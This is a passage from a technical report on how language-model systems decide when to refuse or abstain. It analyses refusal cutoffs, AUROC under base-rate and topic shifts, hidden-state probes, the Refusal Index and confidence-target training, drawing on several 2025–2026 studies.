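| The mix of topics, with accurate probabilities | falls from 87.5% to 43.8% | falls from 25.0% to 3.6% | falls from 0.81 to 0.70 | same |

If both refusal rates stay the same, the scores around the cutoff have not shifted in either class, and any loss from the cutoff comes from the new base rate. If both rates rise or both fall while the AUROC stays the same, the scores of the two classes have probably shifted together. Llama's two transfers between SQuAD and MuSiQue fit this second pattern, since both rates rose in one direction and fell in the other. If the correct refusal rate falls while the false refusal rate rises, the system has become worse on both classes, and moving the cutoff can improve one rate only by making the other worse.

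The second and third rows differ only in the best cutoff, so developers cannot use the refusal rates and the AUROC to detect a change in base rate that accompanies a score shift. They have to estimate the base rate separately. In the last row, both rates fall even though no new cutoff is needed, so a fall in both rates is convincing evidence of a common score shift only if the AUROC has stayed about the same.

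Even then, a shift in the scores does not prove that the cutoff is wrong. Suppose the base rate falls from 50 to 5 percent while all scores rise by 1.47. The two changes cancel out, so the old cutoff of 0 is still the best one. The correct refusal rate at that cutoff drops from 84.1 to 31.9 percent, which would alarm anyone monitoring it, but the system should refuse much less often when so few questions are unknown.

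## When the ranking itself changes

Some losses remain wherever the developer puts the cutoff. Whether they result from a weak score depends on what the cutoff is allowed to vary with, as an example with four questions on two topics shows.

| Topic | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | known | 3 |
| A | unknown | 2 |
| B | known | 1 |
| B | unknown | 0 |

Within each topic, the known question scores higher than the unknown one, so the AUROC is 1 for both topics. Pooling the topics gives four pairs of a known and an unknown question. The known question scores higher in three of them. In the fourth, the known question from topic B scores 1 and the unknown question from topic A scores 2, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

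A single cutoff handles at most three of the four questions correctly. At 2.5, the system refuses the known question from topic B. At 0.5, it answers the unknown question from topic A, and at 1.5 it makes both mistakes. With a cutoff of 2.5 for topic A and 0.5 for topic B, it handles all four correctly.

### One cutoff or one per group

If the system has to use one cutoff for everything, the last 25 percent is ranking loss. If it can recognise the topic, the developer can remove that loss by writing two numbers in the configuration file instead of one. The earlier split of the loss can show both views at once. Let L\*ɢ be the lowest loss with a separate cutoff for each group. Then

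L(t₀) = L\*ɢ + [L\* − L\*ɢ] + [L(t₀) − L\*].

For the four questions, with t₀ = 1.5 and λ = 1, this gives 0.50 = 0 + 0.25 + 0.25. The middle term is the loss from using the same cutoff for both topics. Subtracting 2 from every topic A score would also remove it, so a developer can equally well treat it as a topic-dependent error in the score.

In the normal-score example, suppose that each of many topics shifts all its scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC within each topic is still 0.92, but the pooled AUROC falls to 0.84. When half of the questions are unknown, the best single cutoff classifies 76.0 percent of them correctly, compared with 84.1 percent when each topic has its own cutoff.

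Dividing the questions more finely always lowers L\*ɢ, but the result soon becomes meaningless. If every question is its own group, the best cutoffs give 100 percent accuracy for any score. Groups of two are nearly as bad. Suppose each group has one known and one unknown question and the scores are random. In half of the groups the known question scores higher, and the best cutoff gets both right. In the other half it gets one right, so the worthless score appears to be 75 percent accurate. A group is useful only if the system can recognise it before answering and it contains enough labelled questions to choose a cutoff on some and test it on others.

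The number of groups also affects what the pooled AUROC measures. With two equal groups, half of all pairs compare questions from the same group, but with 24 equal groups, only one pair in 24 does. This is why a shared cutoff could produce so many mistakes in Zhang and colleagues' constructed task even though the AUROC was 1.000 within every scenario.

### Comparing answers and comparing questions

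When a system generates many answers to each question, the answers to each question form a group. *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) points out that picking the best answer only requires a score that ranks the answers within a group correctly. Refusing with one cutoff requires a score whose values mean the same thing across questions.

They tested this with the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, with 100 answers per problem. For each score, they pooled the answers to all problems and calculated the rank correlation between the score and correctness. A negative value means that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Hard problems are those where fewer than half of the answers were right.

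| Score | Base, all problems | Base, hard | Chat, all problems | Chat, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Total probability of the answer | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Average probability per token | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Ratio of probabilities with and without prior reasoning | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.32 | −0.02 |

An answer's total probability falls with every extra token. An answer of 50 tokens with an average probability of 0.95 each has a total of 0.077, while one of 300 tokens at 0.99 each has only 0.049. A short answer to one problem can therefore score higher than a long answer to another, even when the model is more sure of the long one. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length, but the average mainly measures how predictable the wording is, and a chat model can phrase a wrong solution very predictably.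 The researchers calculate the model's verdict in the same way for every problem, by comparing the probabilities of a tick and a cross.

These explanations are plausible, but Cheng and colleagues did not test them separately, for example by comparing answers of equal length. Part of the drop on hard problems also occurs because a rank correlation with a yes-or-no label shrinks when few answers are right. This effect applied to all four scores, but the model's verdict held up best. The average token probability hardly ranked the chat model's answers even within single problems, so differences between problems do not fully explain its poor performance. The study covers one small model family and one benchmark, and the researchers did not set a cutoff or measure refusals.

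A separate cutoff for each question would solve the comparison problem, but a new question has no labelled answers to use in choosing its cutoff. In practice, this loss is therefore ranking loss, and the developer needs a different score.

### What the training examples left out

A developer using a linear probe can also refit its weights on other examples. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of unanswerable examples matters when calibration is the same for both probes.

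The researchers trained logistic regression probes in pairs. They trained one probe in each pair on unanswerable questions with their original passages, such as a question about the Western Bloc with a passage about the Eastern Bloc. They trained the other on the same questions with the passages deleted, which is an easy way to make a question unanswerable. Both probes used the same answerable examples, labels and language model. The researchers then calibrated both on the same labelled examples, all with their passages, and tested them on new articles from SQuAD 2.0 and new documents from RepLiQA.

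| Test set and model | AUROC, passages kept | AUROC, passages deleted | Gap in Brier score | Part of the gap from discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Gemma-2-9B | 0.934 | 0.904 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| RepLiQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.992 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

In all four comparisons, the confidence interval for the difference in AUROC excludes zero, so a new cutoff would not have made the second probe as good as the first. Discrimination accounts for roughly 75 to 90 percent of each gap in Brier score.

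The second probe may have partly learned to detect whether the prompt contained a passage. The experiment can't confirm this, because deleting a passage also changes the prompt's length and content.

Validation on the wrong examples would have hidden the problem. The researchers also tested the probes trained on deleted passages by cross-validation within the SQuAD training articles, at four layers of each model. The AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 when the unanswerable test questions had no passages either, but between 0.534 and 0.924 when they had their original passages. A developer who saw only the first result would conclude that the ranking was perfect and blame the cutoff for any later failures.

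A better ranking can also come with a worse cutoff. In a separate check on the new SQuAD articles, Gemma's probe trained with passages again ranked the questions better than the probe trained without them, but its balanced accuracy at its original cutoff was lower (0.799 versus 0.829). Anyone choosing by balanced accuracy would have kept the probe with the weaker ranking.

The benefit of keeping the passages depends on the type of probe and the layer. Zhang and colleagues compared training with the passages kept and with them deleted, using two types of probe at two layers of each model on both datasets. They combined each probe with the probability that the model gives to a fixed refusal. Keeping the passages gave the lower Brier score in seven of eight comparisons with logistic regression, but in only three of eight with the difference between class means. The reversals were small, with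 deletion ahead by at most 0.004, while keeping the passages was ahead by up to 0.022 in other comparisons. Still, three of the reversals had 95 percent intervals that excluded zero. The researchers give no AUROC for these comparisons, so the reversals could come from ranking or from calibration. Training on real passages is therefore a sensible default for logistic probes, but developers using another method should test both options.

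### The effect on answers

The researchers also had each model answer the 11,873 questions in SQuAD's development set and used the probes to reject answers. They chose the cutoffs on 128 other answers per model to maximise the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Answers rejected | Qwen, passages kept | Qwen, passages deleted | Gemma, passages kept | Gemma, passages deleted |
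|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers | 558 | 1,060 | 157 | 587 |
| Answers to unanswerable questions | 762 | 864 | 1,159 | 1,450 |

For Qwen, training with passages saved 502 correct answers and let through 102 more wrong ones. If each wrong answer costs λ, that is a good exchange as long as λ is below 502/102, or about 4.9. For Gemma the limit is 430/291, or about 1.5. (These counts leave out partly correct answers.)

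Even with a higher penalty, these counts would not justify preferring the other probe, because the cutoffs were chosen for F1 and not for that penalty. With stricter cutoffs, which let through at most 5 percent of the answers to unanswerable calibration questions, the probes trained with passages again had the higher F1 for both models. However, the gain for Qwen was less than a point, and the researchers calculated no confidence intervals for these cutoffs.

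Without any probe, Qwen's answers had an F1 of 81.5. Using the probe trained on deleted passages to reject answers at its F1 cutoff lowered this to 78.7. The probe trained with passages raised it to 82.7, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

### Two kinds of unknown question

So far, this report has treated questions the model gets wrong and questions with no definite answer as one class. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that different readouts detect the two. The study used five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters and sorted the SelfAware questions into three groups: answered correctly, answered wrongly and unanswerable.

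The next table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models. Answer confidence combines the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with the entropy of the first token. Wagner trained each readout separately for the two tasks.

| Readout | Correct against wrong answers | Answerable against unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

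The average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standard units, show where each signal puts the three kinds of question.

| Signal | Correct | Wrong | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability readout | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence groups unanswerable questions with wrongly answered ones, while the answerability readout groups wrongly answered questions with correctly answered ones. The readout could do this because its training labels mark both as "answerable". Wagner checked this by retraining the readout without any wrongly answered questions. On all five models, it still placed those questions much closer to the correctly answered ones than to the unanswerable ones.

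A system should refuse both kinds of unknown question, so its AUROC depends on how common each kind is. Let ω be the share of unknown questions that are unanswerable. Let A₁ be the AUROC for correctly answered against unanswerable questions, and A₂ the AUROC for correctly answered against wrongly answered ones. Then

AUROC = ωA₁ + (1 − ω)A₂.

Wagner does not discuss changes in this mix, but the published figures allow an estimate for Llama-3.1-8B. The answerability readout trained without wrongly answered questions had an A₂ of 0.70. It separated wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and correctly answered questions usually score a little higher than wrongly answered ones, so 0.98 is a reasonable value for A₁. Answer confidence had an A₂ of 0.84. Its A₁ should be similar, because unanswerable and wrongly answered questions have similar average scores.

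| Unanswerable share of unknown questions (ω) | AUROC, answerability readout | AUROC, answer confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Which readout is better therefore depends on the mix of questions, even if the base rate π and the scores for each of the three kinds of question stay the same. A developer monitoring the answerability readout as ω falls would see the correct refusal rate and the AUROC drop while the false refusal rate stayed the same. The readout would seem to have got worse, although only the mix of questions had changed.

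This breaks the label-shift assumption. If π stays the same, the label-shift formula makes no correction. If π changes too, the formula moves the cutoff by an amount that doesn't account for the change in ω.

### Why one combined score may not be enough

The obvious remedy is to combine both signals into one score, but the best combination also depends on the mix. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a question is known are

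(1 − π) · f_correct / (π · [ω · f_unanswerable + (1 − ω) · f_wrong]),

where each f is the density of the observed signals for that kind of question. A change in π keeps the order of the questions, but a change in ω may not.

Suppose the model has low confidence in its answer to one question, but the question looks answerable. The signals for this question are 2 times as likely for a wrong answer as for a correct one, and 0.1 times as likely for an unanswerable question as for a correct answer. The model has high confidence in its answer to a second question, but that question looks unanswerable. Its ratios are 0.2 and 1, respectively. The next table gives the value of the bracket divided by f_correct, so a lower number means the question is more likely known.

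| Unanswerable share of unknown questions (ω) | Unsure, looks answerable | Confident, looks unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1.81 | 0.28 |

The system should trust the first question more when most unknown questions are unanswerable, and the second more when most are ones the model gets wrong. A combined score fitted on the first mix ranks the two questions in the wrong order on the second mix, and changing the cutoff can't correct the order. A system that estimates a separate probability for each of the three kinds of question can avoid this problem by adjusting each probability for that kind's new frequency.

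Wagner instead gave each signal its own cutoff, and the system answers only if a question passes both. The aim was to answer at most 15 percent of unanswerable questions and at most 50 percent of those the model gets wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, this policy kept 12 of the 16 correct answers in the test set, compared with 5 for answer confidence alone and 7 for answerability alone. A learned combination of the two signals kept 13, but the test set has too few correct answers to tell which of the two policies that use both signals is better. On Qwen2.5-3B, none of the four policies passed the statistical check for both limits.

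Two cutoffs have one clear advantage when the mix changes. Each limit applies within one kind of question, so a change in ω or π does not affect it as long as the scores within each kind stay the same.

### High AUROC from easy categories

Comparisons between groups lowered the AUROC in the four-question example, but they can also raise it. Suppose half of a test set's questions are about famous people and half are about obscure people, and the model can answer 95 percent of the first half and 5 percent of the second. A readout that only distinguishes the two groups has an AUROC of 0.95 on this test set. If users then ask about only one group, its AUROC is 0.5.

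Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a question set called ConfabQA to expose shortcuts of this kind. If the known questions in a test are all about famous facts and the unknown ones are all about events after the model's training data ended, a probe can tell them apart almost entirely by recognising recent dates. Kazei therefore added obscure facts from before the training data ended. The results for Qwen3-1.7B are below.

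| Category | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the training cutoff date | 143 | 62.2% |
| Obscure, before the training cutoff date | 153 | 33.3% |
| After the training cutoff date | 488 | 19.5% |

A score that depends only on a question's category, with well-known facts highest and recent events lowest, has an AUROC of 0.68 on this set. Within each category its AUROC is 0.5, because every question there gets the same value.

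Kazei tested what the hidden state adds by comparing a probe with classifiers that used only features of the prompt, such as its words, length, subject area and category. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions alone. Both differences are within the variation between test folds. A developer who reported only the probe's accuracy would have credited the hidden state with information that was mostly available from the prompt.

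However, shortcuts don't explain every probe's accuracy. On balanced samples from two sets of trivia questions, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B was more accurate than the best text classifier, by 25 points on PopQA and 21 points on TriviaQA.

Kazei also moved probes between the three question sets without refitting them. Llama's probes kept on average 81 percent of their advantage over always guessing the more common class, while Gemma 2 2B's probes did worse than that baseline. Kazei takes this as a sign that Gemma's probes rely on content specific to each dataset. That may be right, but accuracy can also fall below the baseline when a cutoff is applied to a set with a different base rate. Kazei would need the AUROC after each transfer, not just the accuracy, to distinguish the two causes.

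Text-only classifiers are an easy check to run because they need no access to the model. The next table compares their AUROCs with those of hidden-state readouts for answerability. The first two rows are from Zhang and colleagues, who used Qwen2.5-7B, and the last two are from Wagner and give ranges over five models.

| Question set | Question text only | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| RepLiQA | 0.982 | 0.996 |
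| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.558 | 0.947 |
| SelfAware | 0.87 | 0.97–0.99 |
| CREPE | 0.59 | 0.69–0.73 |

In RepLiQA a question is unanswerable when its document lacks the answer, which nobody should be able to tell from the question alone. An AUROC of 0.982 without the document must therefore come from the way people wrote the questions. The hidden-state readout may not use the same cues, but its 0.996 is only weak evidence that it compares the question with the document. The 0.947 on SQuAD 2.0 is stronger evidence, because the question text there barely predicts whether a question is answerable.

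The system should use a surface cue, such as a question's category, if customers ask about the same categories as the test set and the model really does know one category better. But the AUROC is misleading when the cue won't be present in real use. A developer can check for this by calculating the AUROC within each category, and by weighting the categories as they occur in real traffic.

The drop was large on CREPE. All its questions come from one internet forum, so its two classes differ much less in style than those in SelfAware. Readouts that Wagner trained on SelfAware had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, only slightly below those of readouts trained on CREPE itself. Most of the fall from 0.97 or more therefore came from the questions rather than from moving the readout. If scores are normally distributed with equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 allows a balanced accuracy of up to 93 percent,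 but an AUROC of 0.67 allows only 62 percent. A developer who responded to the fall by searching for a better cutoff would gain very little.

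## Refusals made by the model itself, where no cutoff is visible

In the systems described so far, a program outside the model blocks an answer when a score falls below a cutoff. A chat model can also refuse by itself, by writing "I don't know". At the start of its reply, the model gives some probability to words that open a refusal and the rest to words that open an answer. Training and the prompt can make refusals more likely for every question at once, which has the same effect as raising a cutoff. The model therefore has an implicit cutoff, and its refusal rate alone doesn't show how well it distinguishes known questions from unknown ones.

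Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and let them decline to answer. The table shows four of the models. Its last column is the researchers' own measure of how selectively a model refuses, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Refused | Answered correctly | Error rate among answers | Refusal Index |
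|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 43% | 19% | 66% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 8% | 86% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 42% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 64% | 0.28 |

Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse almost equally often, but Mistral Large is much better at refusing the questions it would get wrong. The error rate on answered questions also depends on how much the model knows, so it can't replace the index. Mistral Large and GPT-4.1 have nearly the same error rate, although one refuses seven times as often as the other.

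Tests made up only of unanswerable questions have the same weakness as a bare refusal rate. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early method for training models to say "I don't know", raised refusals on three such sets from 2–24 percent for the untuned models to 87–99 percent. The increase could come from better discrimination, a moved cutoff or both, and we can't tell which without the refusal rate on answerable questions.

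*Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) reports that the base Llama 2 7B model refused about 7 percent of unanswerable questions and 7.1 percent of answerable ones, so its refusals carried almost no information about which questions were answerable. The chat version refused 25 percent of the unanswerable questions and 10.1 percent of the answerable ones. By the signal detection formula, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0 to 0.6, so the tuning made the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart, not just more cautious. Its d′ is still far below that of the strong readout in the earlier examples, which is 2.

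### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues define the Refusal Index as the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse a harder question than an easier one.

Estimating these probabilities directly would mean asking every question many times. The researchers instead use two passes. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, and in the second they ask the refused questions again with a prompt that forbids refusing. Each question is then labeled as refused or answered in the first pass, and as right or wrong, which gives four counts.

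To turn the counts into a correlation, the method assumes that each question has two hidden quantities, the model's tendency to refuse it and its difficulty for the model. Both follow a normal distribution, with correlation ρ between them. The model refuses when the first quantity exceeds τ_R and is wrong when the second exceeds τ_W. If r is the share of questions refused and μ the share it gets wrong when it has to answer everything, then

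τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − r),  τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

The method chooses the ρ that makes the four counts most likely, and converts it to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and would get 350 of those wrong. It answers the other 500 and gets 150 wrong. Because it refuses half the questions and would get half of all 1,000 wrong, both thresholds are 0 and ρ = sin(2π(p − ¼)), where p is the share of all questions that are both refused and wrong. Here p is 0.35, so ρ is 0.59 and the index is 0.57. If a new prompt only moves the implicit cutoff, the same ρ predicts the results at other refusal rates.

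| Refused | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Refused questions it would get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 466 | 334 | 42% | 83% |
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 30% | 70% |
| 800 | 166 | 34 | 17% | 58% |

The error rate among answers falls from 42 to 17 percent, but the refusals become less accurate, and the model gets no better at choosing which questions to refuse.

Pan and colleagues tested this prediction with four prompts on SimpleQA. The prompts differed in how strongly they encouraged caution and in how many of their ten worked examples showed a refusal, from none to six. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.08 on average for the index. For three scores that combine correct answers and refusals in simpler ways, it was between 0.19 and 0.46. (The four models listed individually average 0.06 for the index, so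 the published average may include others.)

Across models, the index also had a correlation of 0.85 with a measure that takes more computation. For that measure, the researchers asked each question 100 times, used the share of attempts the model answered as a score, and calculated the score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

Their check of the normal assumption is less convincing. They report that the normal model fitted the counts better on average than three alternatives. But once the two totals r and μ are fixed, only one of the four counts is free to vary, and some value of ρ will always match it, so a close fit to one run doesn't show that the assumption is right. The stability over four prompts is better evidence, because one ρ then has to account for several refusal rates.

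Refusals in the second pass can also distort the index, because the method counts them as wrong answers, which makes the original refusals look justified. The index also needs about 25 percent more questions than simpler scores to reach the same precision. The published table has one visible error, where the estimate of 0.25 for Gemma 3 12B lies outside its own confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

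Model rankings by the index were less consistent than expected if it measured a stable ability. The researchers ranked models in eight settings, the four SimpleQA prompts and four other tests, and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. W was 0.47 for the index and 0.87 for the share of correct answers. When they removed the effects of both the correct answer rate and the refusal rate, the index had the highest W, at 0.49, and the other scores had between 0.30 and 0.39. When they removed only one of the two effects, some simpler scores still had a higher W than the index. The gap with accuracy is partly to be expected, since a model that knows more facts will top most rankings by accuracy. Even so, a model's index on one test is a weak guide to its index on another.

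### Testing the index against a change in base rate

The four prompts changed how often the models refused but left the questions the same, so the experiment does not show whether the index is stable when the share of unknown questions changes. We can check this with the strong readout if we assume that a model's refusals follow it and that the model would get every unknown question wrong. Under label shift, the index then takes the following values.

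| Cutoff | Base rate π | Refusal Index | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 80% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 5% or 95% | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Moving the cutoff hardly affects the index, as Pan and colleagues claim. Changing the share of unknown questions lowers the index by up to 0.12, even though the ranking within each pair of known and unknown questions is as good as before. The index is therefore a good way to compare prompts for one model on one set of questions, but comparisons across question sets need more care.

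The same applies to comparisons between models, because each model's own errors determine its base rate. On SimpleQA, published rates imply that GPT-4.1's error rate under forced answering is between 60 and 66 percent, and Gemma 3 12B's is between 79 and 95 percent. In the table above, raising the error rate from 80 to 95 percent lowers the score by 0.09. A difference of that size could reverse the order of two models with similar scores, but could not explain the whole range from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.

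Differences in the share of unknown questions also complicate the finding that models refuse less selectively when the supplied context lacks the answer. Pan and colleagues tested five models, whose average index was 0.48 on questions about facts from Wikipedia, 0.56 on passages that support a false statement, 0.24 on passages that contradict each other, and 0.32 on passages without the answer. But questions with contradictory or missing evidence have no correct answer, so the researchers had to mix them half and half with the Wikipedia questions to calculate the index. The mixture contains more unknown questions than the Wikipedia set, and it requires the model's tendency to refuse to be comparable between two very different kinds of question.

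The fall is large enough that some models probably have a real weakness. Gemma's index fell from 0.36 on the Wikipedia questions to 0.12 when the passage lacked the answer, while Mistral Large's rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52.

### A model that always says yes

When developers can read a model's output probabilities, they can look for the implicit cutoff directly. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, did this for a task in which the model answers whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Half of their 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

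The researchers then subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES. This margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so the model tended to favour YES more strongly when the conclusion was valid. But every margin was above zero, and their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above it. Since the model says YES whenever the margin is positive, it answered YES to every question, whether or not the conclusion was valid.

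A new cutoff of about 2.9 raised accuracy to 81.0 percent. The researchers fitted the cutoff on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. If the margins of both classes were normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.887 would allow an accuracy of about 80 percent, so adjusting the cutoff further could add little. The original error of 0.50 consisted of about 0.31 threshold loss and 0.19 ranking loss.

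A linear probe on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8 percent, so it could remove about half of the ranking loss. Some of its signal came from the plausibility of the conclusion alone, because a probe on the states of a model that was not given the premises still had an AUROC of 0.817.

Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted cutoff. They moved the mean margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 81.4 percent, but raised the AUROC only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples changed the order of individual questions somewhat (the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79), but the new order was hardly better than the old one. Someone who saw only the answers might have thought the examples had taught the model logic.

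Wording mattered for the same reason. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer labels and order of options, accuracy fell as the mean margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A cutoff fitted for one phrasing gave accuracies of 77 to 83 percent on phrasings with a similar offset, and 63 to 75 percent on phrasings whose offsets were two standard deviations apart. A developer who rewrites the prompt will probably need a new cutoff, even if the model and the questions stay the same.

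The task tests verification rather than refusal, because YES and NO both commit the model to a claim and it had no option to say that it didn't know. The experiment shows that an offset can hide a good ranking, but it doesn't show that this makes chat models refuse too much or too little. Nguyen and colleagues' margin between refusal words and other words is closer to the refusal decision. Its natural cutoff of zero was much less misplaced, since most unanswerable questions fell on the "refuse" side.

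### Where the information is lost

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be uninformative.

| Case | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a new cutoff |
| Concealed | about 0.5 | high | reading the hidden states |
| Absent | low | low | neither |

Qwen3-0.6B's verdicts on the logic task were mostly miscalibrated, but the model also held a little information that its output margin didn't show, since the probe's AUROC was 0.076 above the margin's. The gap was only 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version, so a developer with access to their output probabilities would gain almost nothing from a probe.

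The researchers found the absent case with a maze task. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model judges whether a stated final position is right. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not show whether it was right. Qwen3-0.6B again always said YES. With four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58. With two or three moves, they were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that the model had computed part of the answer without fully expressing it.

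Moving the cutoff wouldn't fix two other failures either. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, ranking almost every invalid conclusion above the valid ones. No cutoff works on a score that runs in the wrong direction, so the developer would have to reverse it. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 113 of 1,200 free-form replies contained neither YES nor NO, which lowered its accuracy to 84.8 percent. Its accuracy was 94.2 percent when the researchers read the margin directly and used a fitted cutoff.

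Training on human preferences doesn't fully explain the tendency to say yes, because the 0.6-billion-parameter base model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before any instruction tuning. The 4-billion-parameter base model had almost none.

### Asking for a stated confidence

If the model has an implicit cutoff, a user might be able to set it by instruction. Kalai and colleagues propose adding to each question a confidence target t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, a model with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right should then answer exactly when that chance exceeds t. Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used penalties of this kind.

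A stated target also makes comparisons fairer, because the same model can be best at every target if it refuses more as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and evaluators can check it by comparing answers and errors at several targets. Kalai and colleagues argue that mainstream benchmarks should include targets, not only special tests of hallucination.

Models may not follow such an instruction. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B 200 trivia questions at targets from 0.60 to 0.95. They compared the original model with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own sampled replies. They also tested a selector, a separately trained copy of the model that scores each proposed answer. An ordinary program then compares the calibrated score with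 the target.

| Method | Coverage, target 0.60 | Coverage, target 0.95 | Error rate, target 0.60 | Error rate, target 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0% | 75.0% | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Trained, penalty follows the target | 29.8% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 24.5% |
| Trained, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 43.0% | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| Learned selector | 45.7% | 1.3% | 16.1% | 0.0% |

A target of 0.95 allows an error rate of at most 5 percent, but the original model's was 43.3 percent because it almost completely ignored the instruction. After training, the model refused more often but was barely more responsive to the target. On the full test of 2,000 questions, raising the target from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by 2.0 points with a penalty that followed the target and by 2.2 points with a fixed penalty. The varying penalty therefore doesn't explain the small response to the prompt.

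The selector followed the target because its cutoff was explicit. It also ranked better, with an AUROC of 0.852 on the full test, compared with 0.779 for the original model's own judgement of its answers. But on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, the selector earned less than a system that always refuses, even though its AUROC there was higher than the original model's (0.787 against 0.648).

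The published figures suggest that a misplaced cutoff caused much of this failure. The original model was wrong on 43 percent of the trivia questions it tried to answer and on 74 percent of the search questions, but Terven and colleagues kept the calibration from the trivia questions. At a target of 0.65, the selector answered 14.7 percent of the search questions, with an error rate of 45.7 percent. With 0.35 points for a right answer and −0.65 for a wrong one, it lost about 16 points per 1,000 questions. The stricter cutoff meant for a target of 0.85 answered 4.3 percent, with an error rate of 33.8 percent. Under the same scoring, that cutoff would have avoided the loss but gained only about half a point, a negligible improvement over refusing everything. The automatic grading also made the answers look somewhat worse than they were, because it rejected some valid ones.

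### Training a model to follow the target

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to respond to the target, at least in part. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, first examined why an earlier attempt had failed. The usual algorithm samples several replies to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If four of eight replies are right, then at a target of 0.5 the right replies get a reward of 1 and the wrong ones get −1. At a target of 0.9, the wrong ones get −9 instead. After the subtraction and division, the rewards are 1 and −1 at both targets, so the larger penalty has no effect.

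The researchers left out the division, but without it, penalties at high targets can become large enough to dominate training. So they multiplied all rewards for target p by (1 − p)^b and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. This scaling doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. When b was fixed at 1 throughout, refusal rates at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were nearly the same.

This helps explain the weak results of Terven and colleagues, who also left out the division but whose rewards correspond to b = 1. Under those rewards, a right answer always scores one point more than a wrong one. If none of the sampled replies is a refusal, changing the target shifts every reward by the same amount, which the algorithm removes when it subtracts the average. The two studies differ in model, data and length of training, so this may not be the only reason.

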